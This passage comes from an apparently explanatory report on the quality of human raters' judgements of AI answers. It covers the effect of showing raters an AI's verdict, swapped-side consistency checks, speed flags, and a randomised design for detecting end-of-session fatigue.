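| Search results and quoted evidence only | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and the AI's verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

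Of the versions tested, only the one with search results and quoted evidence helped raters when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. When the researchers combined evidence-assisted raters with the AI's confident verdicts, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters were unassisted. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. By the third round, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

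Developers should therefore show raters evidence without a verdict, or ask raters to choose before they see one. This probably matters more when time is short, as the earlier experiment on AI advice under time pressure suggests. None of the three rater studies varied the time limit, so they don't measure how much more raters defer when they hurry.

### Checks that suit rating work

Some useful checks are easier to run on raters than on reviewers, because raters handle many short items in software that can control which items they see and record every click.

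One way to check a rater's consistency is to repeat a pair with the left and right answers swapped. A rater who picks the left-hand answer both times has contradicted themselves. Ordinary slips should produce two left-hand choices about as often as two right-hand ones, so a surplus of one kind shows a habit of favouring that side. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend repeating items in different words, to find out whether a rater is responding to the content or the phrasing.

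Very fast ratings should be flagged, because a rater who judges two 500-word answers in 30 seconds can't have read both in full. The rating may still be right, for instance if one answer is in the wrong language, so the flag should lead to a second label rather than a pay cut, which would only teach raters to wait before clicking. Slow ratings aren't necessarily careful either. Shi and colleagues recorded the time spent on every item and found that large increases didn't consistently make raters more accurate.

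Developers should also record when each session began, when the rater took breaks, the time limit and each item's place in the queue. These records are much more useful if the software orders the items at random. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer Review Assignment Strategies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues studied two computer science venues that assigned papers to reviewers partly at random to prevent fraud. The randomness made reviewers' expertise match their papers only slightly less well, and it let the researchers estimate how other assignment rules would have performed.

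Repeated items can then reveal fatigue. Suppose that on Monday, the software randomly assigns ten test pairs to the first hour of each rater's long session and ten others to the last hour. On Thursday, it shows each pair again at the same point in the session, with the sides swapped. Repeating Monday's early pairs late on the same day would be simpler, but if a rater's two choices differed, nobody could tell which was the mistake.

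The table shows what the developer would see in three cases, assuming the longer answer is better in half the pairs. As before, e is the chance of a random error, which determines how often the two choices match.

| What happens by the last hour | Same choice both days, first hour | Same choice both days, last hour | Longer answer chosen, first hour | Longer answer chosen, last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
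| Nothing changes (e stays at 20%) | 68% | 68% | 50% | 50% |
| Random slips increase (e rises to 30%) | 68% | 58% | 50% | 50% |
| Raters just pick the longer answer 80% of the time | 68% | 68% | 50% | 80% |

In the last case, raters no longer judge quality but are just as consistent as before. The developer would notice this only by checking which answers the raters chose, and should run the same check for formatting, tone and agreement with the user.

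Detecting the fall from 68% to 58% would take roughly 360 repeated pairs in each period, or 36 raters with ten early and ten late pairs each. This would add 720 labels. If the developer also gave a random half of the raters a long break before the last hour, it could see whether rest restored their judgement or something else about the end of the day caused the fall.
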